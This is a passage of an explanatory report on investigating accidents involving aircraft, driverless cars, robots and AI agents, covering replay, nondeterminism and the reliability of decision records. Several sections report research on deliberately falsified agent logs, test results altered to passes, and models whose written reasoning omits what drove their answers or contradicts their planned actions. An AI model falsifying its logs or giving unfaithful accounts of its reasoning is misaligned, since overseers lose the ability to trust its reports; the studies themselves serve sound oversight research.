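| The bars were visible when the stall warning began | Recorded | Stated as fact |
| They called for slightly more nose-up | Recalculated from recorded and inferred data | Stated as fact, with limits on accuracy |
| The crew noticed the bars come and go | No direct evidence | "Not sure" |
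| The bars influenced the copilot | Comparison of his inputs with the bars | "Likely" in the analysis, "may" in the list of causes |

After the stall warning began, the aircraft's nose stayed close to the position the bar indicated, which suggests that the copilot was trying to follow it. The bar could have led him to aim for a pitch of about 12.5 degrees, but pilots also learn that figure for a stall warning just after take-off, and he may have remembered it. Earlier, his inputs had been consistent with the bar when it indicated nose-down, but his colleague was also telling him to descend then. Even an exact recording of the bars would not have shown whether he was following them.

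The BEA recommended that European and US regulators require recorders to store the position of the bars and the flight data shown on the right-hand screen. It also asked them to consider extending the requirement to data from every air data and inertial source that the aircraft's systems use. It repeated to the International Civil Aviation Organization an earlier proposal for a camera that films the whole instrument panel, with strict rules on who may see the images. Investigators could then see what the displays had shown without having to recalculate it. The BEA noted that investigators had made many such recommendations over the previous ten years without real progress.

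The hardest question was why the copilot kept pulling the nose up. Investigators ruled out two mechanical explanations. Seat parts recovered from the seabed showed that he had adjusted his seat properly for his build, so an awkward position did not cause the inputs. Data from the control check before take-off showed that he did not pull back unintentionally when he moved the stick sideways. Several psychological explanations remained, such as preoccupation with the aircraft's roll or a wish to climb into clear sky. A recorder can store an autopilot's target, but the copilot never told his colleague what he was trying to do, and the BEA could not determine what pitch or flight path he was aiming for.

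### A pedal reading in Texas

On 19 June 2026, a Tesla Model 3 ran off the end of a residential street in Katy, Texas, and crashed into a house, killing a woman inside. The driver told police that the car's self-driving software was on, according to Fortune (2026).

The NTSB's *Passenger Vehicle Collision with Residence* (2026), a preliminary report published less than four weeks later, also states that the driver had engaged Full Self-Driving (Supervised). This system steers, accelerates and brakes, but the driver remains fully responsible. However, data recovered from the car indicated that the driver had overridden the system by pressing the accelerator pedal to 100%. The car was travelling at more than 70 mph on a street with a 30 mph limit. The street ended at a junction where drivers had to turn right, and security camera footage showed the car going straight on.

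Mode flags alone would have been misleading here, because the system was engaged. The pedal reading showed that the driver had demanded full power. Investigators did not need the software's object list or planned path to establish this, but they would need them to find out how the software had been preparing for the junction.

Tesla's head of AI, Ashok Elluswamy, had given the same explanation three days after the crash. In a post quoted in Engadget's *NTSB investigators confirm Tesla driver overrode Full Self-Driving system in fatal crash* (2026), he put the speed at 73 mph and said the driver was still pressing the pedal after the impact. His account probably came from the same car's data, in which case it is not independent confirmation. The security footage is independent, but it shows the car's path and not the driver's foot. An inspection of the pedal or its sensor would be a useful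 further check, but the preliminary report does not mention one.

The NTSB has not yet determined the probable cause. Pedal data cannot show whether the driver mistook the accelerator for the brake, had a medical emergency or meant to speed up. They also do not show whether a car should let the driver use full power on a short residential street.

An earlier crash in Texas shows what investigators can learn from physical evidence and a system's known limits. In April 2021, two men died in a Tesla in Spring, near Houston. Rescuers found nobody in the driver's seat, which led to suspicions that the car had been driving itself. Fortune (2023) reports that the NTSB concluded the driver had apparently moved to the back seat after the impact. He had hit the front airbag hard enough to deform the steering wheel, so he had been sitting behind it when the car crashed. The NTSB also determined that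 Tesla's Autopilot could not have been in use because the street had no lane lines.

### When reconstruction is enough

Reconstruction works best when there are few rival explanations and the evidence separates them. In Katy, investigators mainly had to decide whether the power demand came from the driver or the software, and one signal distinguished the two. For Mars Polar Lander, seven explanations remained, and there were no descent data to separate them.

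Investigators also need to understand the relevant physics well. Engineers can calculate the fall of a lander from a known height with some confidence, but they could not model the opening of Schiaparelli's parachute well, and the simulation of the A330 had to stop soon after the aircraft passed the limits of its tested flight conditions. Investigators can sometimes extend those limits with new tests. Airbus flew special test flights at a similar weight, altitude and speed to find out when the crew of flight 447 would have felt the vibration that precedes a stall. When the angle between the wings and the oncoming air reached about 10 degrees, test pilots judged the vibration strong enough to deter them from pulling up further. Flight 447 reached that angle about six seconds after the continuous stall warning began.

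Investigators also need the software and hardware, or close copies, to test. They could examine Mars Polar Lander's leg sensors and the logic that used them, and simulate how Schiaparelli's control system responded. Engineers had written the rules these programs followed and could read them, which is not true of an end-to-end driving network.

Finally, outward evidence is enough only when the question is about motion or control, not reasons. It established who was accelerating the Tesla and what made the A330 climb, but not why either person acted as they did.

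An incomplete explanation of an accident can still be enough to prevent another. A false touchdown signal was dangerous for any lander with the same design, whether or not one had destroyed Mars Polar Lander. The BEA likewise did not need to prove that the copilot had followed the flight director before recommending that regulators review the system so that the bars either disappear or give appropriate orders during a stall warning.

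### What the system's own sensors missed

Reconstruction can also expose errors in what a system sensed, because it can draw on outside evidence. Schiaparelli's computer was running its ground equipment while the lander was still 3.7 kilometres up. A perfect record of the computer's decisions would have included the negative altitude it had calculated and shown why the thrusters stopped. But investigators would still have needed the laws of motion, the radar data or the orbiter's photographs to show that the lander was in the air.

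On flight 447, outside evidence exposed a fault in the stall warning. The warning sounds when the angle of the wings to the oncoming air exceeds a threshold that depends on the aircraft's speed. The cockpit voice recorder captured two warnings, lasting 0.9 and 0.4 seconds, within ten seconds of the autopilot disconnecting. The data recorder's stall warning parameter missed both because they were so brief.

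The speed probes were unreliable at that point, so investigators calculated the speed from the aircraft's movement over the ground, the wind and the air temperature. At the calculated speed, the second warning should have lasted about two seconds longer, and another should have sounded shortly afterwards. The BEA concluded that ice had probably made all three speed measurements far too low, which raised the threshold and silenced the warning. These brief warnings may have led the crew to distrust the alarm when it later sounded continuously for 54 seconds.

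## Can a recorded decision be run again?

The recorder on Air France flight 447 did not store the position of the flight director's bars, but investigators could recalculate it because a computer had set the bars by fixed rules. The result was uncertain mainly where inputs were missing. *Replay*, or running the same software again on recorded inputs, applies this idea to a whole autonomous system. It falls between storing all the internal state and inferring it from outward traces. If a recorder keeps the raw inputs, the state at the start of the recording and the exact software version, engineers can recompute the rest.

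Engineers could rerun the shuttle's software on the saved sensor data to recover its forecast that the cyclist would stop, so the recorder would not need to store the forecast itself. They could also examine values nobody had thought to log, such as the planner's score for a path with early braking. The drawback is that the recorder has to keep the raw sensor data, which takes a lot of storage.

A replay runs the software's decision-making again, whereas the playback that Uber gave the NTSB after the Tempe crash only displayed recorded data.

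### What has to match

*Repair or Resample?* (2026), a paper on debugging groups of language-model agents, sets four conditions for a reliable replay:

- The task, code, settings and starting state are the same.
- Each internal step gives the same result whenever it starts from the same state and input.
- The recording includes everything from outside that affects the state, and the order in which the system ran its tasks.
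- Before the replay supplies a recorded response, it checks that the software has made the same request at the same point.

An outside service does not have to return the same answer again, because the replay uses its recorded answer. Memory addresses and network delays can also differ between the original run and the replay. The following list applies these conditions to the shuttle.

| What must match | What could happen otherwise |
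|---|---|
| Starting state | The count of forecasts starts at zero instead of two, and the shuttle brakes later |
| Sensor data, and the order and timing of internal messages | The planner works from an older forecast |
| Software build and network parameters | The rerun shows what a different version would have done |
| Map and settings | The planner applies a different braking threshold |
| Random draws | The planner considers different paths |
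| Processor and numerical software | Rounding pushes a borderline detection to the other side of its threshold |

### Messages in a different order

Many robots run on ROS 2 (Robot Operating System 2), a framework in which separate components exchange messages. *One Behavior, Out of Order* (Huang, Khodabandeloo and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a detector that finds objects in camera images and a planner that computes a command every 20 milliseconds from the latest detections. In one run, the planner bases its command at 40 milliseconds on the third image. In another, the detector takes slightly longer, so the planner uses the second image, even though the code and the images are the same.

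In *Deterministic Execution of ROS 2 Applications via Lingua Franca*, Teper, Lin and colleagues (2026) measured this effect on a benchmark modelled on the self-driving software Autoware. They ran it 20 times for a minute each and looked at the six message streams that feed its planner, which form 15 pairs. In 12 pairs, the share of cases in which one message came before the other shifted by more than ten percentage points between runs, and in three of those 12 the usual order reversed. Once the system had settled, the average delay from lidar to control signal ranged from 2.8 to 87.4 milliseconds, depending on when two timers happened to start. The shuttle travels 0.85 metres in the 84.6 milliseconds between those two delays.

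Both teams remove the variation by fixing when messages count as having arrived. In Huang and colleagues' scheme, a component reads its inputs when it starts and releases its output after a set delay, however quickly it finishes. Teper and colleagues convert ROS 2 programs to run under Lingua Franca, a coordination language that orders events by a logical clock. The order of events was then identical in all 20 runs, but the average delay rose to about 101 milliseconds. Their converter rejects some common designs, such as two components publishing on the same channel.

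In *RSLCPP*, Sagmeister, Weinmann and colleagues (2026) replayed recorded lidar data through a program that estimates a vehicle's movement. Under ordinary ROS 2, the results varied from run to run on two of the processors tested, and on a slow one the program lost track of the vehicle's position. When the team held the order of execution constant, all the runs gave the same results on every processor.

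A rerun can give the same result every time and still differ from what happened in the accident. If the shuttle was running ordinary ROS 2 when it hit the cyclist, its planner might have used the second image, while a rerun with a fixed order uses the third every time. Sagmeister and colleagues intend their tool for simulation and debugging, not for vehicles in service. Investigators can reliably replay an accident only if the vehicle followed a fixed schedule while driving or logged the order in which it processed its messages.

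### Sums that depend on their order

Computers round numbers, so the order of addition can change a total. In an extreme example from Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ gives 0, but 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) gives 0.1. Neural networks add up long lists of numbers, and graphics processors split these sums into parts. The split can depend on the batch size, which is the number of requests processed together. On a shared server, other people's requests can therefore change the rounding in the calculations behind an answer.

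Thinking Machines asked a language model the same question 1,000 times, with the model set always to choose the highest-scoring next token (a word or part of a word). The model gave 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Richard Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". When the model used routines that add numbers in the same order regardless of batch size, all 1,000 responses were identical. In a separate speed test, such routines took 42 seconds to do work that the normal ones did in 26.

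Rounding can change what a model does as well as what it writes. In *BlockLock*, Qi, Reviriego and colleagues (2026) tested 188 requests that required a model to call a software function. For two of them, the model produced a different call when only the arrangement of the batch changed. In another of their tests, one token's score moved from 24.625 to 24.5, which reversed the ranking of two tokens and changed the text that followed. Their remedy keeps the protected request in a fixed position and shape within the batch. *LLM-42* (2026) describes another remedy, which is to generate text the fast way, check it and roll back when the check finds a mismatch.

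A setting labelled "deterministic" may not guarantee that a rerun gives the same result. In *Vosti*, Qin, Du and colleagues (2026) tested such modes in two widely used serving programs, vLLM and SGLang, while varying the batch, how the program divided the prompt, and its reuse of earlier calculations. vLLM's mode gave identical scores in every test with a Llama model, but both programs' modes produced mismatches with a Gemma model. The team's own engine, whose design they checked with formal proofs, matched in all 5,488 comparisons across seven models.

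Rerunning a decision on different hardware can also change the result. *EigenAI* (2026) reports identical results in 10,000 runs on two machines with the same type of graphics processor, but differences of about one ten-millionth in the scores between two types. Small differences can grow in a long calculation. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, ran models under 12 combinations of processor type, processor count and batch size. One model's accuracy on a mathematics test had a standard deviation across the combinations of about 9 percentage points with 16-bit numbers and zero with 32-bit numbers.

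A driverless car's computer does not handle requests from other users, so it avoids the main problem that Thinking Machines identified. But engineers who replay the car's data on a different processor could still get different rounding. That could matter a great deal if a detection score was close to its threshold, though it is unlikely to matter if the score indicated near certainty.

Even an inexact rerun can expose a false claim about which software was running. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) compared a language model's output with a trusted rerun from the same random seed. Within 300 tokens, this comparison could detect almost perfectly whether the provider had substituted a version of the model compressed to 4-bit numbers.

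### Has the rerun reproduced the decision?

Investigators can tell whether a rerun reproduced the original decision only by comparing it with something recorded at the time, and the answer depends on what they compare. Liu and Lu (2026), in *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation*, replayed 71 failed runs of a software agent that used simulated apps. When they set the declared random seed once at the start, 42 reruns matched the originals in printed output, database changes and test results. When they reset the random generator before every interaction, 68 matched. A seed fixes only where a sequence of random numbers begins, so a replay also has to be at the right place in the sequence. Most of the mismatches were only in the printed text, though, and the gap between the two methods shrank from 26 runs to four when only database changes and test results were compared.

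Reruns can also match on every check and still behave differently afterwards. For one original run, Liu and Lu found that both methods reproduced the outputs, databases and test result but left the random number generator in different positions. The same request for a password reset code then produced different database entries.

A short decision record is therefore useful even to engineers who plan to rely on replay. If the shuttle logged each forecast and brake command with a timestamp, the engineers could check the rerun against each entry.

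### When the world would have responded

If the software is unchanged, a faithful replay puts the shuttle in the same places as before, so the recorded images still match its position. Changing the software can move the shuttle away from where the images were recorded. For example, if engineers correct the forecast and the replayed shuttle starts braking 2.8 seconds before the original impact, it stops two seconds later, after 10 metres. The real shuttle covered 19.9 metres in those two seconds, so by then the recorded images show the street from almost 10 metres too far forward.

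An *open-loop* test runs the changed software on the fixed recording. It can show what the software would have detected and when it would first have acted differently. The software's outputs after that point are less informative, because they respond to recorded scenes that the shuttle would not have encountered.

A *closed-loop* simulation calculates the shuttle's new motion, generates sensor data for its new position and moves the other road users. It needs models of the brakes, the sensors and the people nearby. The recording shows what the cyclist did while the shuttle kept coming, but not what they would have done if the shuttle had slowed. They might have ridden on, stopped or hurried across, and a driver behind the shuttle might have run into it.

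These assumptions matter most when the margin is small. With the corrected forecast, the shuttle stops 15.5 metres short of the point of impact, so it avoids the cyclist under almost any assumption. If it had instead started braking 1.2 seconds before the original impact, it would have reached the point of impact 0.35 seconds later than it did, at 2.2 metres per second. By then, a cyclist who kept riding at 4 metres per second would have been 1.4 metres further on and perhaps out of the way, but one who hesitated would still have been in the way. In its analysis of the Tempe crash, Volvo allowed for this uncertainty by simulating 20 versions of the pedestrian's movements.

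### From a rerun to a cause

Winfield and colleagues take their counterfactual test from Why-Because Analysis, a method developed by Peter Ladkin and colleagues. Investigators first establish the facts, including "unevents", things that should have happened but did not. They put the accident at the top of a graph, find the factors without which it would not have happened, and then look for the causes of those factors in the same way.

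The graph for Rose's accident has two events at the top: her fall and the robot's failure to raise the alarm. Nothing the robot did leads to the fall, so the investigators conclude that the robot did not cause it.

Investigators usually have to rely on judgement to decide what would have happened without a given factor. When that factor is in the software, they can instead change it alone, run the recording again and see whether the decision changes.

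Changing one rule at a time can mislead when several rules block the same action. At Tempe, Uber's software had both the one-second delay and the rule against braking hard when that could not prevent a collision. According to the NTSB, it also limited how quickly braking could build up, to 5 metres per second squared each second, which Uber later raised to 20. Without the first two rules, and with peak braking still at 7 metres per second squared, a car starting 22 metres away at 19.3 metres per second would have hit the pedestrian at about 35 mph under the old limit and 24 mph under the new one, instead of 39. Raising the limit alone would have achieved nothing, because the other two rules would still have prevented hard braking.

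Engineers therefore need to test combinations of changes and, if chance affects the decisions, rerun each combination many times. *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) describes a method that resamples one step of a software agent's run, lets the agent continue, and repeats this to measure how the share of bad outcomes changes. When a failure requires two wrong steps together, the method divides responsibility between them by averaging over combinations of changes. In an artificial case with two equal causes and one irrelevant step, it gave the causes scores of 0.44 and 0.45 and the irrelevant step about zero. The demonstrations use mock tools, so their results depend on assumptions about how the outside world would respond.

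### Uber's rerun of the Tempe crash

When NTSB investigators asked what difference Uber's later changes would have made, the company ran the sensor data from the crash through its September 2018 software. Uber reported that this version would have detected the woman and correctly classified her as a pedestrian about 88 metres away, 4.5 seconds before the original impact. It would have predicted that she would cross the car's path and started controlled braking more than four seconds before impact.

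The data came from a car that had not braked for her, so the inputs could not respond to the new software's actions. That is acceptable here because the main result is when the new software would first have acted differently. The car also had ample room to stop. Four seconds before impact, it was travelling at about 20 metres per second with roughly 78 metres to go. It could have stopped by braking at 2.6 metres per second squared (20² divided by 2 × 78), far below Uber's emergency threshold of 7. If the simulation was accurate, the new software would very probably have prevented the collision.

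It is much harder to say which change made the difference. The new rules for emergencies probably played no part, since braking that early would not have counted as an emergency. Keeping an object's earlier positions when its label changed might have corrected the predicted path even if the labels had stayed wrong, but it does not explain why the new version labelled the woman correctly. The correct label may have come from changes to how the software combined sensor data, or from the "other changes" that the NTSB mentions but does not list.

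To isolate the cause, Uber could first have rerun the software version involved in the crash. If it had reproduced the original sequence of labels, that would have shown the test was faithful. Engineers could then have added the retained positions alone, the new sensor processing alone, and finally both. The NTSB report describes no such runs.

It also does not describe any independent check of the result. Uber ran the test itself and had an interest in showing that it had fixed the fault. Its engineers had about six months to learn from this crash, so success on this recording is weak evidence that the software would detect other pedestrians on other roads. A more demanding test would use recordings the engineers had not studied, and would count false alarms as well as missed pedestrians. Uber told the NTSB that false alarms had not increased, but it was then testing its cars at no more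 than 25 mph, while the car in Tempe had been travelling at almost 45 mph.

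## When is a decision record wrong or unreadable?

The NTSB had to take much of Uber's rerun of the Tempe crash on trust. Investigators face the same problem with decision records, because the system under investigation usually writes them. A record can look complete and still be false. Even a true record may be of little use to a human reader, especially with neural networks.

### A valid record can be false

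Brandes separates four easily confused properties of a decision record. A record has *conformance* if it contains the required fields and its parts agree with one another, which a program can check. It has *adequacy* if its answers are specific enough to use, which a reader must judge. For the shuttle, "cyclist predicted to stop at the line" would be adequate, but "no action required" would not. *Fidelity* is how accurately a record states what the system did and on what basis. *Merits* concern whether the decision was right. Investigators would want a faithful record of the shuttle's bad forecast, even though it would document a wrong decision.

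Brandes tested how much a program can check, using three invented records about a dataset label, the release of an image and a change to a clinical-trial registry. Brandes made 164 variants of these records, each with one defect. Ordinary validation, which checks that required fields exist and hold the right type of data, rejected all 51 variants with a missing required field and none of the other 113. It also accepted a record in which all 19 fields that should explain the decision were blank. Three further checks caught the remaining defects, but Brandes had designed the checks and the defects together, so the result does not show how well the checks would work on real records.

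Brandes rewrote the label record so that it described a split vote as unanimous and left out the remaining doubts, and the false record passed every check. A reader would not have noticed anything wrong either, because the same text could have been a true account of a different vote. Only outside evidence, such as the voting platform's own log, could show that it was false. Another record also passed, although the stated rule was misapplied to true facts. A reader could find that error by applying the rule to the evidence listed in the record.

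Compulsory fields do not prevent wrong or unreadable records, because people can fill them with anything. Brandes examined 25 statements in which online platforms explained why they had restricted content or accounts. In one, the required field for the facts contained only "VIDE", French for "empty". In another, the platform admitted that staff had copied a date from elsewhere so that the form would upload.

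### Reasons written afterwards

Brandes treats timing as part of fidelity. Someone who writes down a reason after an accident knows how the decision turned out, and may choose the reason that best excuses it. Even an honest engineer may settle on the first explanation that fits. If the shuttle's operator wrote a week later that a parked van had hidden the cyclist, a reader could not tell whether this was an accurate account or a rationalisation. For the same reason, US courts are wary of justifications that government agencies offer after acting. In a 2020 decision that Brandes cites, the Supreme Court limited review to the grounds an agency gave when it acted.

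One of Brandes's checks flags any record created more than 24 hours after the decision. But the creation time is an entry in the record, so whoever falsifies the recorded reason can falsify the time too. An outside time-stamping service can prove that a record existed by a certain time, but not that its contents were true.

People also alter genuine records. Chappidi, Cobbe and colleagues (2025), in *Accountability Capture*, surveyed 100 professionals in 21 countries who build, manage or use algorithmic systems. Fifty-eight agreed that record-keeping had changed their organisation, and 50 of the 58 considered the changes positive. But 23 said that employees had tried to resist or evade record-keeping. One described colleagues making "mass changes to information" to meet performance targets and reversing them after the audit. The paper names falsification as a risk but does not measure how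 common it is, and some of the 23 described people who avoided record-keeping because they struggled with the technology. The survey shows that the problem exists, but an investigator can't use it to estimate how likely a given accident record is to be false.

### What a hash chain protects

The usual defence against alteration is a hash chain. A hash function turns any data into a short code, and finding different data with the same code is practically impossible. The recorder computes each entry's code from the entry and the code before it:

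hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁, entryᵢ)

If someone changes the third entry, h₃ and every later code no longer match. Someone who controls the whole file could recompute every code, so an outside party needs to hold a recent one for comparison. *Auditable Agents* (2026) grades log protection from none, through append-only and hash-chained logs, to digitally signed logs.

None of these methods protects against an entry that was false when the recorder wrote it. In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested this with aider, a coding harness (the program that connects a language model to its tools and writes the log). They added a hash chain to aider and then made it falsify its log. In 14 runs it left out a reply from the model, and in another 14 it added a sentence the model had never produced. The chain verified as intact in all 28 runs.

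A log can also omit events unintentionally. Dai and colleagues ran another harness, SWE-agent, as released. When the model sent several tool calls in one reply, the harness rejected the reply and recorded neither the reply nor the rejection. This or a similar fault affected 19 of 28 runs with one model, and nothing in the logs showed that anything was missing. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) describes a tamper-evident log but explicitly lists completeness as a non-goal.

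Logs are most likely to lose entries when the system is under stress, which is also when investigators most need those entries. *No Decision Without a Record* (2026) points out that several designs write their records in the background or keep running when logging fails. A stricter design withholds each decision until its record is safely stored. That may suit a program that sends emails, but a shuttle can't delay braking until a record is written to disk.

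Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, prove that a log written only by the audited party can never establish that it is complete. Suppose the shuttle's operator claims that every hard braking in March had a justified cause, and its signed log contains three, all justified. The log would be identical if there had been a fourth, unjustified braking that the software never logged, so no method that uses only the log can rule this out. Reliable evidence of one unjustified braking is enough to disprove the claim, but proving it takes independent evidence that would have revealed any missing event.

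Careful reading is a poor substitute for that evidence. Dai and colleagues altered one item in each of 115 logs, then asked people and language models whether the altered and original logs had been changed. The language model that best distinguished them flagged 49% of the altered logs and 5% of the originals. Panels of three people, deciding by majority, flagged 37% of the altered logs and 10% of the originals.

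### A second record in other hands

Dai and colleagues had much more success with a second log, kept outside the harness. It stored all traffic between the harness and the model, every process the harness started and every file change. A program then compared the two logs. If an item appeared only in the outside log, the harness had omitted it, and if a message appeared only in the harness's log, it had been fabricated or altered. In 84 runs, with the comparison rules fixed in advance, the program found 64 of 66 deliberate alterations and raised no false alarms.

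The method works only if the harness cannot bypass the second log and nobody rewrites it. The researchers blocked every other network route and obtained the model provider's copies of all 708 model calls, which matched the log exactly. Few accident investigators could do the same. At Tempe, the second record came from the Volvo's own modules and covered only the car's motion.

*Blockchain-inspired Event Recording System for Autonomous Vehicles* (Guo, Meamari and Shen, 2018) proposed that nearby cars record a crash with their own sensors, and that a separate group of cars verify the data and add them to a hash-linked record. If a car recorded its own speed as 20 mph and three nearby cars measured a higher speed, investigators would suspect the first car's speed sensor. The proposal had not been tested when the paper appeared, and on an empty road there would be no other cars to record the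 crash.

### A faithful record of a mistaken input

A perception log records what the system perceived, which may differ from what was there. Uber's log correctly recorded that the software had labelled a woman with a bicycle as a vehicle. Chain-of-custody procedures and hash chains do not help with such an error, because the record itself is intact.

Dai and colleagues created a software version of this problem. In 14 runs, they inserted a program that changed failed test results to passes before either the model or the harness's log received them. The outside log of model traffic therefore contained the same false results. But the researchers' second log also covered the processes that the harness started, including the test's exit code, a number that shows whether a program succeeded. The exit code revealed the change in all 11 runs in which a test had failed, and there were no false alarms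 in 14 unaltered runs.

The two accounts of the model's traffic agreed because they shared a source. Similarly, if the shuttle's camera was faulty and missed the cyclist, the shuttle's object list, forecast and plan would agree with each other but be wrong. Investigators would need evidence that did not pass through that camera, such as a shop's video, tyre marks or damage to the bicycle, though rain and traffic can destroy physical evidence.

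### A complete state that is hard to read

An end-to-end driving network may have no object list to save. A recorder could instead store the network's *activations*, the numbers its units produce as it processes an image. Together with the inputs and parameters, these fully record the calculation, but they don't include a readable statement such as "the cyclist will stop".

A probe is an interpretability tool, a simple program trained to find a particular fact in a model's activations. In *Perceives but Doesn't Brake*, Cercola, Luo and colleagues (2026) used probes on Alpamayo-1.5, an NVIDIA driving model that writes a short explanation and plans a path. They built pairs of simulated scenes that were identical except for a stationary obstacle in the car's lane. A probe scored 0.998 at telling which scene had the obstacle, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. Yet 58.1% of the planned paths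 ran into the obstacle.

A probe shows only that information is present, not that the planner uses it, so an investigator with only the probe's result might conclude too readily that the model had detected the obstacle and chosen to drive on. To find out what the planner used, Cercola and colleagues removed its inputs one at a time on recordings of real driving. Removing the car's recent motion changed the planned forward movement roughly ten times as much as blanking the cameras did. When the researchers steered the planning process with the obstacle's exact position, the collision figure fell to 14.5%, which shows that the model could plan a stop.

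These experiments required a working copy of the model, so stored activations alone would not have been enough. Probes trained on one simulator's images also could not reliably detect hazards in another's until the team retrained them. *Would this change your answer?* (2026), which tests explanations of language models by experiment, found that interpretability tools brought no improvement. For now, an investigator can use such tools to suggest a cause but should confirm it by changing the input and rerunning the model.

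### When a model writes its own reasons

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer. Investigators can read this text easily, but it may leave out what determined the answer. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) describes models that make an error in their written steps, then reach the right answer without writing the correction, so following the written steps would give a different result.

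Researchers can test whether a model's explanation is faithful by asking a multiple-choice question twice, the second time with a hint that favours one option. If the model switches to that option, the hint probably influenced it, and a faithful explanation should mention the hint. In a 2025 experiment by Chen and colleagues, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%.

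*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) extended the test to 12 models with publicly available parameters, using 498 questions and six kinds of hint. In 41,832 runs, hints changed 10,276 answers. Depending on the model, the reasoning acknowledged the hint in 39.7% to 89.9% of these cases. These figures depend partly on the scoring method, since three methods applied to the same cases gave results up to 12.9 percentage points apart. A separate keyword count found signs of acknowledgement in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only 28.6% of the final answers. A company that saves only the answers would therefore lose much of this evidence.

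Driving models allow a more direct test, because researchers can compare the text with the planned path. Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026) did this with real driving scenes in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*. They checked whether the path ended on the side the text had named. They also measured how far the path moved when they rewrote the decision in the text or deleted the text. The last two columns give that movement as a percentage of the change from blanking the cameras, after subtracting the effect of a harmless paraphrase.

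| Model | Path matched the stated side | Effect of rewriting the decision | Effect of deleting the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA | 66 of 74 scenes | 10% | 26% |
| Alpamayo-R1 | 59 of 121 scenes | 15% | 7% |
| Alpamayo-1.5 | 71 of 155 scenes | 19% | Under 1% |

For the two Alpamayo models, the stated side predicted where the car would end up about as well as a coin toss. The test is somewhat crude, since a car that moves slightly left on a right-hand bend still ends up to the right, but AutoVLA did much better on it. AutoVLA's text usually matched its path, yet changing the decision stated in the text made less difference than removing the text. An explanation can therefore match an action without having caused it. *Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought* (2026) notes that some driving models produce the text and the path separately from the same visual features.

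Cercola and colleagues found a similar gap when they turned a stopped vehicle sideways across the lane, 8 metres ahead. The share of explanations that called for a stop rose from 10.4% to 99.0%, but the average planned distance changed by only 0.41 metres. A log of those explanations would therefore make the car seem more cautious than its planned movements were.

Several teams are trying to tie the text more closely to the action. *Drive the Thoughts* (2026) compares the two while the car is driving, which could catch a model that writes "stop" and plans to continue, but not a plausible reason that had no influence on the path. *Neuro-Symbolic Drive* (2026) trains a model on explanations taken from the internal state of a rule-based planner. Those explanations are faithful to the planner, but a model trained to imitate them could still write one reason and act on another.

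### Evidence that can disagree

Comparing a record with other evidence is informative only if a false record would probably disagree with that evidence. Suppose investigators think there is an 80% chance that the shuttle's record gives the right time for the start of braking. They expect a street camera to agree with a correct record 95% of the time and with an incorrect one 10% of the time. If the camera agrees, the probability that the record is correct rises to about 97%. If it disagrees, the probability falls to 18%. If they instead used telemetry that copies its times from the same computer, an incorrect record would also agree 95% of the time, so agreement would leave the probability at 80%.

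The decision record can also correct the outward evidence, as the logged plan for a right turn did at Tempe. When the two disagree, investigators cannot assume that the decision record is wrong. On American Airlines flight 587, the misleading rudder values came from the flight data recorder.

Telemetry can contradict only entries that would have affected the machine's motion. If the shuttle's record contained a braking command 2.8 seconds before impact, the street camera footage would show that the entry was false or the command was not carried out, because the shuttle kept its speed. But if someone changed "predicted to stop" to "not detected", the shuttle's motion would be consistent with either entry. To check that entry, investigators would need to replay the original sensor data through the exact software version the shuttle was running, preferably using copies that the operator could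 not have altered.

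## Do better records lead to better findings in tests?

Each accident described so far happened once, so nobody can tell what the same investigators would have concluded from different evidence. An experiment can vary the evidence, and researchers who stage an accident or put a fault into a program also know the cause, so they can check an investigator's findings against it. Only a few of these experiments have used human investigators, and the rest have used software.

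### Staged robot accidents

In February 2024, volunteers in Bristol acted out an accident with an exoskeleton, a powered frame worn to help with lifting. The exercise was part of RoboTIPS, the research project behind the ethical black box. *A Simulated real-world upper-body Exoskeleton Accident and Investigation* (Winfield, Webb and colleagues, 2024) describes the scenario. Paul, a warehouse worker wearing the exoskeleton, scuffles with a colleague, Mike, who falls and hurts his back. Mike says that Paul used the machine's extra strength to push him, which Paul denies. Paul then goes back to work without a supervisor, and a box falls on his face. The organisers had disconnected the exoskeleton's power.

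Two investigators arrived after the performance, knowing only what type of robot was involved. They inspected the scene, interviewed the witnesses and then read the recorder's log. The recorder was set up to log 12 values once a second: four muscle-sensor readings, two commands to the elbow motors, and the position, torque and temperature of each elbow. Because of a fault that day, the log had no muscle-sensor readings.

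The log showed no arm movement at the time of the scuffle, which suggested that Paul had not pushed Mike. However, the investigators had low confidence in this finding because they lacked the muscle data. The log could also have missed a shove that began and ended between two readings.

The investigators were highly confident that the exoskeleton had lost power during Paul's accident, because every value in the log dropped to zero. They were right, but the zeros could also have meant that the recorder had failed. Their debriefing led to a proposal for a "heartbeat" entry to confirm that the robot was switched on and working. Paul also said that the exoskeleton had stopped responding to his movements, and the paramedic could not move Paul's arm because the frame was stiff, so investigators without the log might also have suspected a power failure.

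The exercise suggests that the log was useful, but it does not measure how useful, because no second team investigated without the log. Comparing the two levels of confidence does not measure this either, because the muscle data were missing for both accidents and the questions were different. The published scenario does not specify whether Paul pushed Mike, so there is no right answer to check that finding against.

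RoboTIPS designed its exercises without a comparison group from the start. *What Could Possibly Go Wrong?* (Winkle, Jirotka and colleagues, 2020) proposed a protocol in which investigators receive the recorder data along with the witness statements, and no group works without the data.

The project's other exercises had the same limitation. In April 2022 it staged a pilot based on the fictional case of Rose and her care robot, with a man playing "Ross". Winfield (2022), in *Our first mock social robot accident and investigation*, reports that two investigators correctly worked out the robot's role from the log and sometimes unreliable witnesses. According to RoboTIPS (2025), investigators also reached the correct answer when the project staged the full version that July. The two teams investigated much the same accident, but both had the log.

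In June 2023, the project staged the investigation of an incident but not the incident itself, to avoid simulating psychological harm to a child. In the scenario, a girl had become attached to a robot dog, and a software virus then changed its behaviour. The investigators identified the cause from the log and the testimony. Winfield and colleagues had expected to stage an accident with an autonomous vehicle, but the third exercise used the exoskeleton instead.

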